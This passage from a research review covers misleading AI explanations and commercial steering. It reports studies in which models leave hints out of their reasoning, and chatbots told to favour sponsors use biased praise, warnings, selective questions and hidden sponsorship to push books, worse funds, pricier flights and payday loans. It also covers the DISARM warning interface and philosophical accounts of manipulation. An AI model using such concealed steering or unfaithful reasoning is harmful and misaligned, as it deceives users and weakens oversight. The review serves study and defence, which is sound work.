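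The third experiment showed a clear benefit from written explanations. In it, 80 students answered LSAT (American law school admission test) questions, which require following a verbal argument. The AI was again right 60% of the time.

| What students saw | Correct answers | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Error recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer alone | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and the AI's written explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
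| Answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Students with the AI's explanations did better than the AI itself, which is rare in this field. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people can check a written argument more easily against a written question than against a picture. But the two tasks also used different models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the puzzle rationales and ChatGPT-5 the LSAT ones), so the task may not be the only reason. The benefit for accuracy is large, but the evidence on error recovery is questionable because the paper reports identical test results and effect sizes for both measures. One of the results may be a copying error.

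Even with the best explanations, students failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes. A good explanation can help people who are able to check each step against the question, but a user who asks a chatbot about a drug or a tax rule often has nothing to check the explanation against.

### What a chatbot's reasoning panel shows

Many chatbots now show some of their "thinking" along with an answer. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) write in *Explaining Too Much?* that companies present this as transparency. But *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not show users the actual reasoning traces. Their users see what appears to be a summary, which is another new text that can leave out more.

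In the exam experiment, summaries helped some participants and hindered others. Participants who said they already knew the answer to a problem judged the AI's answer correctly 79.2% of the time with a summary and 63.6% with the full trace. Those who thought they could solve the problem given more time did worse with a summary (51.8%) than with the trace (61.7%). These subgroups are small, but the second result is worrying because it concerns people who feel able to judge an answer they aren't sure about.

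More basically, the trace may not mention everything that affected the answer. Suppose a user writes, "My accountant says I can deduct this. Can I?" The mention of the accountant changes the chatbot's answer to yes, but the chatbot cites only tax rules. The user will think she has a second opinion, when the chatbot has only repeated her accountant's opinion with new reasons. The rules it cites may be real, in which case this is selective disclosure.

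Researchers test for this by asking a model the same question with and without a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Young reports that in 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

Young then tested 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was not consistently higher for larger models.

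These higher figures do not show that models have become more open since 2025. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek R1, nearly twice the earlier figure for a model of the same name, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judging was more lenient, and the company hosting the model may have updated it. Judging the same responses a different way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. The percentages are therefore useful mainly for comparing models and hints within one study.

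The reasoning acknowledged some kinds of hint much more often than others. It did so in 79.4% of cases when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, in 53.9% when it was a professor's opinion, and in 35.5% when it was a claim that the model had given the same answer before. Users are more likely to mention an expert's opinion or an earlier answer than a stolen answer key, so the hints that models most often leave out are also the most realistic.

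Users who see only the final answer learn much less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases where a model had given the hinted answer, searching the reasoning and the answers separately for words related to the hint.

| Where words connected with the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
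| Neither | 11.8% |

In an extreme case, the reasoning of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B contained such words 93% of the time, but none of its 819 answers did. In only 19.6% of cases, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B left out of its answer a hint that its reasoning had mentioned. Whether users learn about the hint can therefore depend on which model the deployer chooses and whether the deployer shows the reasoning.

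The word search probably exaggerates how much the reasoning reveals. It counted words such as "consistent", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can appear in a long passage that has nothing to do with the hint. Reasoning can also mention the hint without openly relying on it. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the search found a relevant word in 97.6% of cases, but the stricter judge in *Lie to Me* found that the reasoning openly relied on the hint in only 53.9%.

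Neither of Young's studies tested the summaries that commercial chatbots display, so they do not show how often a summary keeps the reasoning's mention of a hint. The user with the tax question can try a rough version of the test herself by asking again in a new conversation without mentioning her accountant. She would need to do this several times, because a chatbot's answers can also vary by chance.

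## Shopping and banking assistants that justify a sponsored choice

Shops and banks often earn more when customers pick one product over another, so they can profit from an assistant that gives good reasons for the more profitable product and leaves out the reasons against it. A chatbot that repeats an accountant's opinion also misleads its user, but the company behind it earns nothing extra from the mistake.

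These assistants justify a recommendation rather than explain how a model works. A reason such as "you said you like slow mysteries" is about the book and the reader. Fidelity is not relevant here, because nobody uses the justification as a stand-in for the model, but faithfulness and selective disclosure still matter. If a hidden instruction to favour a sponsor determined the recommendation, a justification that mentions only the plot is unfaithful and omits a fact that most buyers would want to know. In the experiments below, the researchers wrote the hidden instruction themselves, so they knew what the assistant was leaving out.

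### Advertising in chatbots

Google extended ads to AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, on desktop in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026, *Just Ask for a Table*). OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026 and reportedly reached annualised revenue of about $100 million from them within six weeks. In August it extended them to 31 European markets. The ads are most likely to appear when people ask for product recommendations, in 10% to 14% of sessions, according to a measurement by Lurie and colleagues cited in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026). On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, which subjects it to independent audits and to duties concerning risks to consumers.

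An ad beside an answer is different from an instruction that changes the answer. The experiments below show what a deployer could achieve. None of them tested the ads that OpenAI or Google sell, so they aren't evidence of what these companies do.

Hidden favouritism would be hard to spot from outside. In September 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google Search, three times each. When ChatGPT recommended products, it stated a preference in the first person, such as "my pick", 79% of the time, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for Google Search's AI Overviews. Repeating a question changed whether the answer called any product the best for 27% to 40% of the questions, depending on the service, so a recommendation that changes within a few hours may have nothing to do with a sponsor.

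Researchers often query chatbots through an API, the connection software developers use, because it is easier to control. For the same question, ChatGPT's API and its public website shared on average only 12.0% of the web domains they cited. An audit of what customers see therefore has to use the version they use.

### Choosing a book from a persuasive chatbot

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495. Software secretly marked as sponsored a random fifth of the books it showed. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

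| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first and neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

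Someone who picked at random would choose a sponsored book 20% of the time, so putting sponsored books at the top of the search page made almost no difference. Comparing the second and third rows is more informative, because both groups used a chatbot that put sponsored books first. Persuasion alone raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points. The five models did not differ significantly.

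Participants in the fourth row knew from the start that the chatbot would promote some products, and they could see which ones. They still chose a sponsored book more than half the time. The drop of 5.7 points from the unlabelled version was not significant (p = 0.47), and the two groups took part about two weeks apart. The labels may have helped a little, since the margin of error includes a reduction of up to about 12 points, but even that would have left most of the chatbot's influence intact.

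Salvi and colleagues suggest that the label identified a product as sponsored without showing people that the chatbot's reasons were a sales pitch. A label on one book also doesn't correct what the chatbot has said about the others. Some chatbots presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero, and they accounted for most of the low scores. When the chatbot hid its purpose, only 14.6% of participants reported any bias, but the books they named were sponsored 68.0% of the time. Hiding the purpose also reduced the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 20.5 percentage points.

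After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. In each group, between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. This is weak support for Salvi and colleagues' view that the chatbots created real conviction, because about two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. When the researchers then revealed which books had sponsors and offered the choice again, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group with a persuasive chatbot, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The share barely changed in the search group.

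### Praise for one book and warnings about the rest

Salvi and colleagues sorted the chatbots' sales techniques into eleven types and compared how often each appeared in descriptions of sponsored and other books. When instructed to persuade, chatbots used superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books. They were also 43 points more likely to make plausible claims about a sponsored book's reputation that the catalogue did not support. Demonstrably false claims were rare, with a difference of 3 points.

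Other techniques involved saying less about the alternatives or describing them more negatively. Suppose a reader asks for a crime novel. Without saying anything false, the chatbot could write a paragraph about how well the sponsored one suits her love of Scottish settings, then describe its rival as "a detective story, though some readers may find it slow".

| Technique | Difference with instructions to persuade | Difference with instructions to hide it too |
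|---|---|---|
| Linking the book to the reader's own tastes | 65 points more often for sponsored books | 33 points more often |
| Caveats and warnings | 55 points more often for other books | 38 points more often |
| Flat, minimal descriptions | 42 points more often for other books | 8 points more often |
| Length of description | 67 words longer for sponsored books | 29 words longer |

The warnings and the flat descriptions were the strongest predictors of whether someone would choose a sponsored book. When the chatbot warned only about the unsponsored books, people were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored one than when it treated all books alike. The difference was about 19 points for flat descriptions and about 12 for linking a book to the reader's tastes. Praise did not predict the choice, probably because the chatbot praised nearly every sponsored book.

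These are associations, because the chatbots chose their own techniques in response to each customer. A reader who already leaned towards the sponsored book may have prompted different replies from the start. But the pattern fits the route experiment by Masters and colleagues, in which a comparison that left out the faster routes worked much better than flattery. It also explains why a "Sponsored" label is a poor defence. The label is on the praised book, while much of the steering is in the few words about the others.

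### Two funds, one always better

The sponsored books were chosen at random from lists of readers' favourites, so a participant who followed the chatbot probably got a decent book. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested a choice in which one option was always worse. In April and May 2026, participants set up a savings plan with six equal payments into a fund that followed an imaginary share index. They first decided how much of 100 units of play money to invest each time, then chose between two funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees.

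Fund A took an order commission of 2 units from each payment and a management fee of 9% of the final value. Fund B took 6 units and 3%. Each looks cheaper on one fee. The final value is:

(payment − order commission) × (1 − management fee) × growth of the index

The growth is the same for both funds, so it cannot change which is better. Only the first two terms matter:

| Payment | Fund A | Fund B | Better fund |
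|---|---|---|---|
| 45 units | 43 × 0.91 = 39.13 | 39 × 0.97 = 37.83 | A |
| 100 units | 98 × 0.91 = 89.18 | 94 × 0.97 = 91.18 | B |

The two funds leave the investor with the same amount of money when the payment is about 66.7 units. If the payment is smaller, A leaves the investor with more whatever the market does, and if it is larger, B does. Taste or appetite for risk therefore can't justify choosing the worse fund.

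Some investors chose a fund alone, while others first talked to a human adviser or a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The chatbot had to promote a randomly chosen fund. In one version, the chatbot came from the investor's "bank", a role played by another participant, who earned £2.50 if the investor picked the promoted fund. The human advisers earned the same commission.

| Source of advice | Correct choices when it promoted the better fund | Correct choices when it promoted the worse fund |
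|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated interest | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better fund. The chatbot with no stated interest raised that share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. The bank's chatbot had nearly the same effects.

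GPT-5 mini was capable of giving the right advice: when the researchers simply asked it for the better fund, it was correct for 99% of 1,000 randomly drawn payments. But with two fees to compare, it could also make a true argument for either fund. For example, a chatbot could recommend Fund A to someone investing 100 units because its order commission is only 2 units instead of 6, and say little about the management fee. The chatbots mentioned fees in 90.8% of their conversations and the human advisers in 80.5%, but these figures don't measure how often either left out the fee that mattered.

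### What investors knew about the bank

Investors with the bank's chatbot knew that someone at the "bank" would get a bonus that depended on their choice, but they did not know which fund would trigger it. They therefore could not tell whether the bonus was a reason to doubt advice such as "choose Fund A", because the bank might have earned it from the better fund. In the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), Herweg concludes that transparency about the use of AI is not enough. The experiment supports that for a general notice, but it did not test a specific one, such as "we earn more if you choose Fund A". The book labels were specific and also made little difference, although readers choosing a book had no single correct answer to check the chatbot against.

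Investors also had little reason to check the advice. At the experiment's exchange rate, picking the worse fund cost an investor at most about 9 pence on average, while the bank could gain £2.50. People might read advice about their real pension more carefully, but they might also trust it more because real fees are harder to compare.

The University of Bayreuth stresses that biased advice misled even capable investors. Among people who invested 67 units or more, 87.7% chose correctly alone, but fewer than half did when a chatbot promoted the worse fund. The 87.7% may owe less to skill than it seems. Among people who invested less, only 28.1% chose correctly alone, and the other 71.9% also chose Fund B. Most people in both groups apparently picked the fund with the lower management fee, which is the right choice only for large investments. Greubel and colleagues mention this possibility.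 In many cases, then, the chatbot led people to abandon a rule of thumb, and not necessarily a calculation.

### Chatbots compared with human advisers

The bank's chatbot steered investors more than lay advisers did, by 9.9 points towards the better fund and 13.6 points towards the worse one. For the chatbot with no stated interest, the differences were 7.1 and 14.4 points. Many lay advisers may not have understood the fees well enough to argue for either fund. The chatbots' results were closer to those of professionals, but this comparison is less certain because only 200 investors talked to a professional. When professionals promoted the worse fund, 38.4% of investors still made the right choice, compared with 34.8% for the two chatbots combined, and the difference was not significant.

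Investors usually sent only one message, whether to a chatbot or a person, so longer conversations do not explain the chatbots' advantage. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was on a scale from 1 to 9. The chatbots averaged 6.22 and the humans 4.73. Adjusting for these ratings shrank the gap in success from 12.2 points to 2.2. But GPT-5 mini had also written the chatbots' advice, and may have given higher ratings to its own style.

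A bank that wants to sell a worse fund can already pay people to recommend it, and the professionals in this experiment were effective at it. A chatbot offers similar influence at very little cost per customer. That influence can also help customers. Among people who invested small amounts, the bank's chatbot raised the share of correct choices from 28.1% to 85.6% when it promoted the better fund.

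### Advisers that users still call helpful

Customer satisfaction is a poor test of whether an assistant has a hidden aim. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary decisions about purchases or personal conflicts. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI adviser. One adviser worked for the user's benefit, a second had a hidden aim, and a third had a hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics.

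For purchases, people moved to a harmful option in about 60% of cases with either manipulative adviser, compared with 28.3% or 35.8% with the neutral one (the paper gives both figures). For personal conflicts, the rates were about 42% with the manipulative advisers and 12.8% with the neutral one. Stating the aim was enough, and the list of tactics added almost nothing, so a deployer would not need to know any psychology.

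Most people still found the manipulative advisers helpful. For purchases, the share was 86.8% for the adviser with only a hidden aim and 78.9% for the one with tactics. Sabour and colleagues call these rates comparable to the neutral adviser's 97.5%, but they are lower, so some users did sense a difference. Unprompted, 28.9% of those who had talked to the adviser with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with none in the neutral group. A company that tracked only the share of satisfied customers would see mostly good results and could miss a problem that it might notice by reading their comments closely.

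### Steering by choosing what to ask

An assistant can also steer a customer before it recommends anything, because whoever chooses its questions also chooses which of the customer's preferences will count. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found a question to narrow down what the user wants in 82% of ChatGPT's product recommendations, 94% of Gemini's and 97% of AI Overviews'.

Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, gives an example with two pairs of headphones, scored from 0 to 10.

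| | Price | Comfort | Battery life | Another feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones A | 103 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Headphones B | 114 | 10 | 6 | 4 |

Suppose the sponsor sells B. The assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" Battery life is the same for both products, so the question can only favour B, which is more comfortable. One customer cares mostly about comfort, and B is the better choice for her. Another cares mostly about a feature the question leaves out, a little about comfort and least about battery life. He also truthfully answers "comfort" and gets the same recommendation, although A would suit him much better. Li's formula weights the scores by the customer's preferences and subtracts a little for a higher price. For him, it gives A a value of 0.760 and B a value of 0.525.

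The two conversations are identical, so an auditor who reads them cannot tell which customer got bad advice. Every statement in them is true, and the recommendation follows from the customer's answer.

Li tested this with simulated customers in 40 cases. One model asked a question, the simulated customer answered honestly, and a separate model that was not told who the sponsor was recommended a product. With neutral questions, it recommended the sponsored product in 40% of cases. The rate was still 40% when the assistant was told that the platform would benefit from one product but that it should remain helpful. The rate rose to 70% when the assistant was explicitly told to ask about the sponsor's strength and avoid asking about its rival's. The customer was worse off in 12 of the 40 cases and better off in none.

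This is evidence that the method can work, but it doesn't show that any shop uses it. The study had no human shoppers, all its products followed one template, and each conversation had a single question. A customer who volunteered what she cared about would defeat the method. The mild instruction had no effect, which suggests that a sponsor would have to ask for this kind of steering deliberately.

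An auditor can catch this steering by examining the assistant's questions. Li had another model check 20 of the steered conversations, and it found every recommendation consistent with the customer's answer, including five where the customer had lost out noticeably. When the same model checked whether the question had covered the real trade-off between the products, it found that none of the 20 questions had.

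### Requests that customers can add

Some models favour sponsors after much weaker instructions than those in the book experiment. In a 2026 study, Wu and colleagues had 23 models act as a booking site's travel assistant and told them the site had sponsorship agreements with certain airlines. Most of the models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as a comparable one. They did so more often for users who seemed well off (64.1%) than for users who seemed poorer (48.6%).

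Maier and colleagues repeated the study with ten open models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The sponsored flights cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the others $500 to $700. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, ranging from 17% to 81% by model. When a user had asked to book the cheaper airline, the open models still brought up the sponsored one in 42% of trials, and 72% of those replies did not clearly disclose the sponsorship.

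The concealment figures are uncertain because a language model judged the replies. GPT-4o found a concealed sponsorship in 33% of all the open models' replies, while another model found one in only 5% of the same replies. The rate of sponsored recommendations also varied with the judge, from 47% to 71%.

Maier and colleagues then added a short request to the user's message.

| Request | Sponsored recommendations, ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
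|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The last request was the most effective, and its result hardly depended on the judge. It also worked better than an instruction from the booking site to serve only the customer, which lowered GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%. But the table may not deserve the credit the paper's title gives it, because the request also told the model to pick the cheapest flight, and that instruction alone worked almost as well in the open models. The study did not test a request for a table alone.

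The test was also easy for the customer in two ways. The customer could choose between the flights on price alone, which wouldn't be enough for choosing a novel or a pair of headphones. The customer's message also listed both flights, so the assistant could not hide either one. A shop's assistant usually picks which products to show, so even a neutral table can omit the best one. Someone who suspects this would have to look for alternatives elsewhere.

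A comparison is little help to someone who should not buy any of the products. In another test, a user described money troubles to an assistant instructed to promote payday lenders, companies that make short-term loans at very high interest. The two OpenAI models promoted such loans in all 200 trials and the open models in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues counted a reply as promotion if it named a lender or this kind of loan, even as a warning. They estimated the resulting error at below 2% after reading 30 replies, too few to establish such a low figure. But the count would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion that these models rarely refused.

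### An interface that shows the tactics

Customers cannot add the right request if they don't suspect anything. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) presents DISARM, an interface that points out manipulation during a conversation. After the chatbot's third reply, the interface shows a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under a reply shows whether the pressure in it is emotional, cognitive or social. Users who click on the reply see the relevant phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic, how it may work on them, and the hidden aim it may serve. A summary shows how many replies have used such tactics so far.

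The researchers tested DISARM with 488 Americans who asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The chatbot tried to steer everyone towards a harmful belief, such as one in favour of risky investments. Participants rated how true the belief was from 0 to 100, before and after the chat. On average, those with an ordinary chat window moved 15.3 points towards the belief, and those with DISARM moved 3.3 points.

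That is a much larger effect than the "Sponsored" label had on book buyers. One likely reason is that DISARM addressed the chatbot's arguments, while the label addressed only the product. This is uncertain because the two experiments differ in many other ways. For example, Smith and colleagues measured beliefs instead of purchases, and their chatbot had harmful aims instead of a sponsor. They also had no group that saw only the first notice, and that notice alone may have caused much of the effect.

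Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the study cannot show whether DISARM made people more discerning or just more suspicious. With an honest assistant, false alarms could drive people away from good advice. People with DISARM rated the chatbot as much less ethical and less well-intentioned than the others did. They were also less inclined to act on its advice, but this difference was smaller. They went along with the chatbot without resistance in 40.5% of their messages and challenged its motives in only 4.6%. They disputed its claims about six times as often as they challenged its motives.

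DISARM's interface displayed the tactic and aim that the chatbot had chosen when planning each reply. The main obstacle to using it outside a laboratory is that it could not detect tactics from the text. When two of the researchers tried to identify tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, with scores between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's agreement with them was barely above chance, with scores of at most 0.11, and Smith and colleagues gave up on detecting tactics from the text. For now, an interface like this needs access to the assistant's instructions or plans, which only the deployer can provide.

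## When a misleading explanation is manipulation, and who answers for it

The chatbots that sold books and funds had written instructions to favour one product, so most people would readily call them manipulative. The lender's refusal letter is a harder case. An applicant lost 30 points for her postcode, 12 for a short job history and 10 for a missed payment, and the letter named only the last two. Everything in it was true, it put no pressure on her, and whoever drafted it may have meant well. Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, so whether the letter qualifies depends on which account one accepts.

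### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) defines manipulation as hidden influence, "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power", and contrasts it with persuasion and coercion. A car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work late can persuade them, by arguing that summer customers shop in the evening or by offering overtime pay, or coerce them by threatening their jobs. Either way, the team knows what she is doing and can say afterwards why it complied, whereas people who are manipulated don't notice that someone else has taken control of their decisions.

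Like persuasion, the letter gives the applicant reasons and leaves her to decide what to do, but she doesn't know that the lender cut the largest item from a longer list. That omission influences her, because she will spend a year working on her job history instead of asking about her postcode. She may reason well from what she was told, but Susser and colleagues accept that manipulation can work on someone who decides rationally.

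Their account is less clear about a careless lender. They call manipulation an attempt to change someone's behaviour, which suggests a purpose. In a later article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they add that online manipulators target and exploit people's decision-making vulnerabilities. Many readers of explanations have such a vulnerability because they assume that the reasons they see are the ones that mattered most. A lender that knowingly relied on this assumption would fit the definition, but one that carelessly sent a standard template probably would not, even though its letter would do the same damage.

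Susser and colleagues also hold that manipulation undermines autonomy. A reply, *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argues that a manipulated person can still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims a loss of autonomy has to test for it. This dispute matters little to the applicant, who wastes a year and misses her chance to challenge the postcode penalty whether or not she has lost autonomy.

### The feeling of clarity

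Nguyen argues in *The seductions of clarity* that people cannot investigate everything, so they need some sign that they have thought enough about a matter. They keep looking when something confuses them and stop when it feels clear. But something can feel clear to people who don't understand it, so anyone who can produce that feeling can get them to stop before they find the flaw. Nguyen calls this epistemic seduction. Its opposite, epistemic intimidation, makes people afraid or uncomfortable about thinking otherwise.

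This describes the letter better than hidden influence does. A refusal without reasons would leave the applicant puzzled, and she might ring the lender. Two reasons that she recognises from her own records feel like an answer. The lender might not even need to hide the omission, since many applicants would still feel that they understood if the letter ended with "other factors may have contributed".

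Nguyen presents the idea as a plausible hypothesis, and experiments on AI explanations only partly support it. The students who solved visual puzzles became more confident after seeing an explanation, but no more accurate. But Ehsan and Riedl's participants admired a robot that explained itself in unlabelled numbers, even though the numbers were not at all clear. People may also stop asking questions because they assume they can't understand the matter.

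A good explanation also ends inquiry. If the letter had put the postcode first, the applicant would have correctly felt that she understood the refusal. Applying Nguyen's account therefore requires comparing what readers think they understand with what they do understand. Xuan and colleagues measured something close to this when they asked people questions that they could not answer from an explanation.

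### Explanation hacking

In *Explanation Hacking* (2024), Sullivan and Kasirzadeh criticise recourse explanations, which tell people what feasible change would get them a better decision. A deployer can usually choose among many such explanations. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare this choice to p-hacking, in which a scientist tries different analyses until one gives a significant result, and note that it can happen intentionally or not. They want explanations to aim at understanding instead.

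The letter could easily come from a recourse rule, such as "print only factors that applicants can change". Such a rule spares applicants advice they can't follow, but it also removes age, sex and, in practice, postcode, which are the factors an applicant would most want to challenge. It also shifts responsibility from the lender to the applicant. The letter attributes the refusal to her work record and her missed payment, when 30 of the 52 points she lost came from the lender's decision to penalise a postcode.

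The letter also fails as advice, since following it leaves her five points short. Suppose the lender had instead told her that a guarantor would add 30 points, and she found one and got the loan with a score of 578. The letter would then have worked as recourse, but she still wouldn't know that the lender marks down everyone on her street, so Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's objection would still apply. An applicant who only wants the money might not care, but the objection matters more to people who want to judge whether the system is fair.

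### Whether manipulation requires intent

In 2019 Chromik and colleagues applied the idea of dark patterns to explanations. A company that puts an explanation behind five clicks so that few people will read it is using a dark pattern. Ehsan and Riedl's explainability pitfalls can have the same effect without anyone intending it, and the user sees the same screen in both cases.

One reason to require intent is that "manipulator" is an accusation, and a designer whose explanation template misleads users by accident may not deserve it. Goethals and colleagues don't count providers as manipulators if they serve a user badly by accident, for example because they did not know what she wanted.

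The intent behind a language model's behaviour can be impossible to trace. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) defines dark patterns in these models as manipulative or deceptive strategies, "whether intentional or emergent". A chatbot may flatter its users because its owner wanted them to stay longer or as a by-product of training, and outsiders often cannot tell which. Judging the behaviour by its effect on users avoids that problem, but it does not distinguish companies that manipulate users deliberately from those that do so through carelessness.

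Nguyen suggests a way to handle cases in between. A place can be hostile without anyone having made it so, as a good pastry shop is to someone on a diet. In a footnote, Nguyen draws on the philosopher A. W. Eaton's idea that an accidental feature acquires a function if people keep reproducing it because of its effect. Suppose a lender tries ten versions of its refusal letter and keeps the one that brings the fewest complaints. After several rounds, the surviving letter may never mention postcodes. Its function is then to keep applicants quiet, even though nobody at the lender decided to hide the postcodes.

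Many companies select designs in this way, using sales figures or satisfaction scores. Satisfaction scores might not screen out a manipulative adviser. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that in Sabour and colleagues' experiment, 86.5% of people with a personal problem called the adviser with a hidden aim helpful, compared with 87.2% for the neutral adviser.

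Whether a letter misleads depends on its effect on readers, but how much blame the lender deserves depends on what it knew and could have checked. A lender that chooses its letters based on complaint figures is responsible for that procedure, even if it never reads the chosen letter closely.

### The case for leaving things out

Every explanation leaves things out, and choosing what to leave out is a large part of explaining well. An investigator who is asked why a house burned down mentions the faulty heater but not the oxygen in the air, and nobody considers that deceptive. A list of all 300 inputs to a credit model would be more complete than a letter with two reasons, but less useful to most applicants. In the apartment experiments, even a starting amount and two weights seemed to distract people.

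Full disclosure can also help fraudsters evade a bank's fraud detection and let competitors copy a scoring formula. Even honest applicants can make a rule less reliable by following it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) point out in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* that when many people act on the same advice, they change the data on which the lender will train its next model, and the advice may stop working.

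Suppose a letter leads a thousand people to open savings accounts. If savings mattered only because careful people tend to have them, the new accounts make savings a weaker sign of carefulness, and the next model may give them less weight. A lender could reasonably say that it keeps quiet about such a factor to spare applicants wasted effort.

These arguments show that an omission is not wrong in itself. A first test for telling fair selection from withholding is whether the missing fact would have changed what the reader did. Mentioning the oxygen would have changed nothing, but mentioning the postcode would have led the applicant to complain instead of continuing to try to improve her work record.

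Some omissions that fail this test are still fair, such as leaving out what triggers a fraud alarm. A second test for these is whether the deployer could tell the reader its reason for the omission without defeating the purpose of the omission. A bank can tell customers that it doesn't reveal what sets off its alarm because criminals would use the information, but a lender can't tell an applicant, "We left out your postcode because you would have complained." Under this second test, which borrows from Susser and colleagues, influence that works only in secret is wrong, but a company can keep its formula private as long as the reader knows that something is missing and why.

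A dishonest lender could announce a respectable rule, such as naming only factors that applicants can change, mainly to keep postcodes out of its letters. To be fair under that rule, the lender would also have to tell the applicant that an unlisted factor lowered her score more than the two listed ones did. This would give her a reason to ask questions without revealing the formula. The statement has to be about her own case, because general notices, such as the warning to the law students in the bail study, have tended not to work.

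### How approval shifts the blame

Many deployers have a person approve what an AI system proposes, and the explanation also gives that person reasons to put on file. Suppose the lender's software proposes the refusal, shows a loan officer the job history and the missed payment, and she agrees. If the applicant later complains, the file will show that a person considered two sound reasons and signed. The lender can say the officer decided, the officer can say she relied on the explanation, and the software company can say its product only gives advice.

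Ordinary users do not agree on who is to blame either. Shi and colleagues showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. Participants blamed the companies and developers, the model, or the users, and often described the responsibility as shared or unclear.

It is fair to hold the officer responsible if she was free to disagree and knew enough to do so. An explanation that omits the postcode keeps that knowledge from her while making her look well informed. If the software had shown her no reasons, the gap in her knowledge would at least have been obvious to everyone, including her.

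### Anthropic's experiment with expert analysts

In October 2026, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* how easily an AI agent could steer people whose expertise was supposed to be the safeguard. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran the experiment. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent does the work and the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

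The 50 participants were practitioners of causal inference, which means working out from data whether one thing causes another. They used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to analyse data about a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members an advisory service, and had to recommend extending the service or ending it. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the four analytical decisions they faced before making that recommendation.

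| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Compare levels, adjusting for other differences | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
| Farms covered | All members | Only farms enrolled in the service |
| Weighting | By production | Every farm counts equally |

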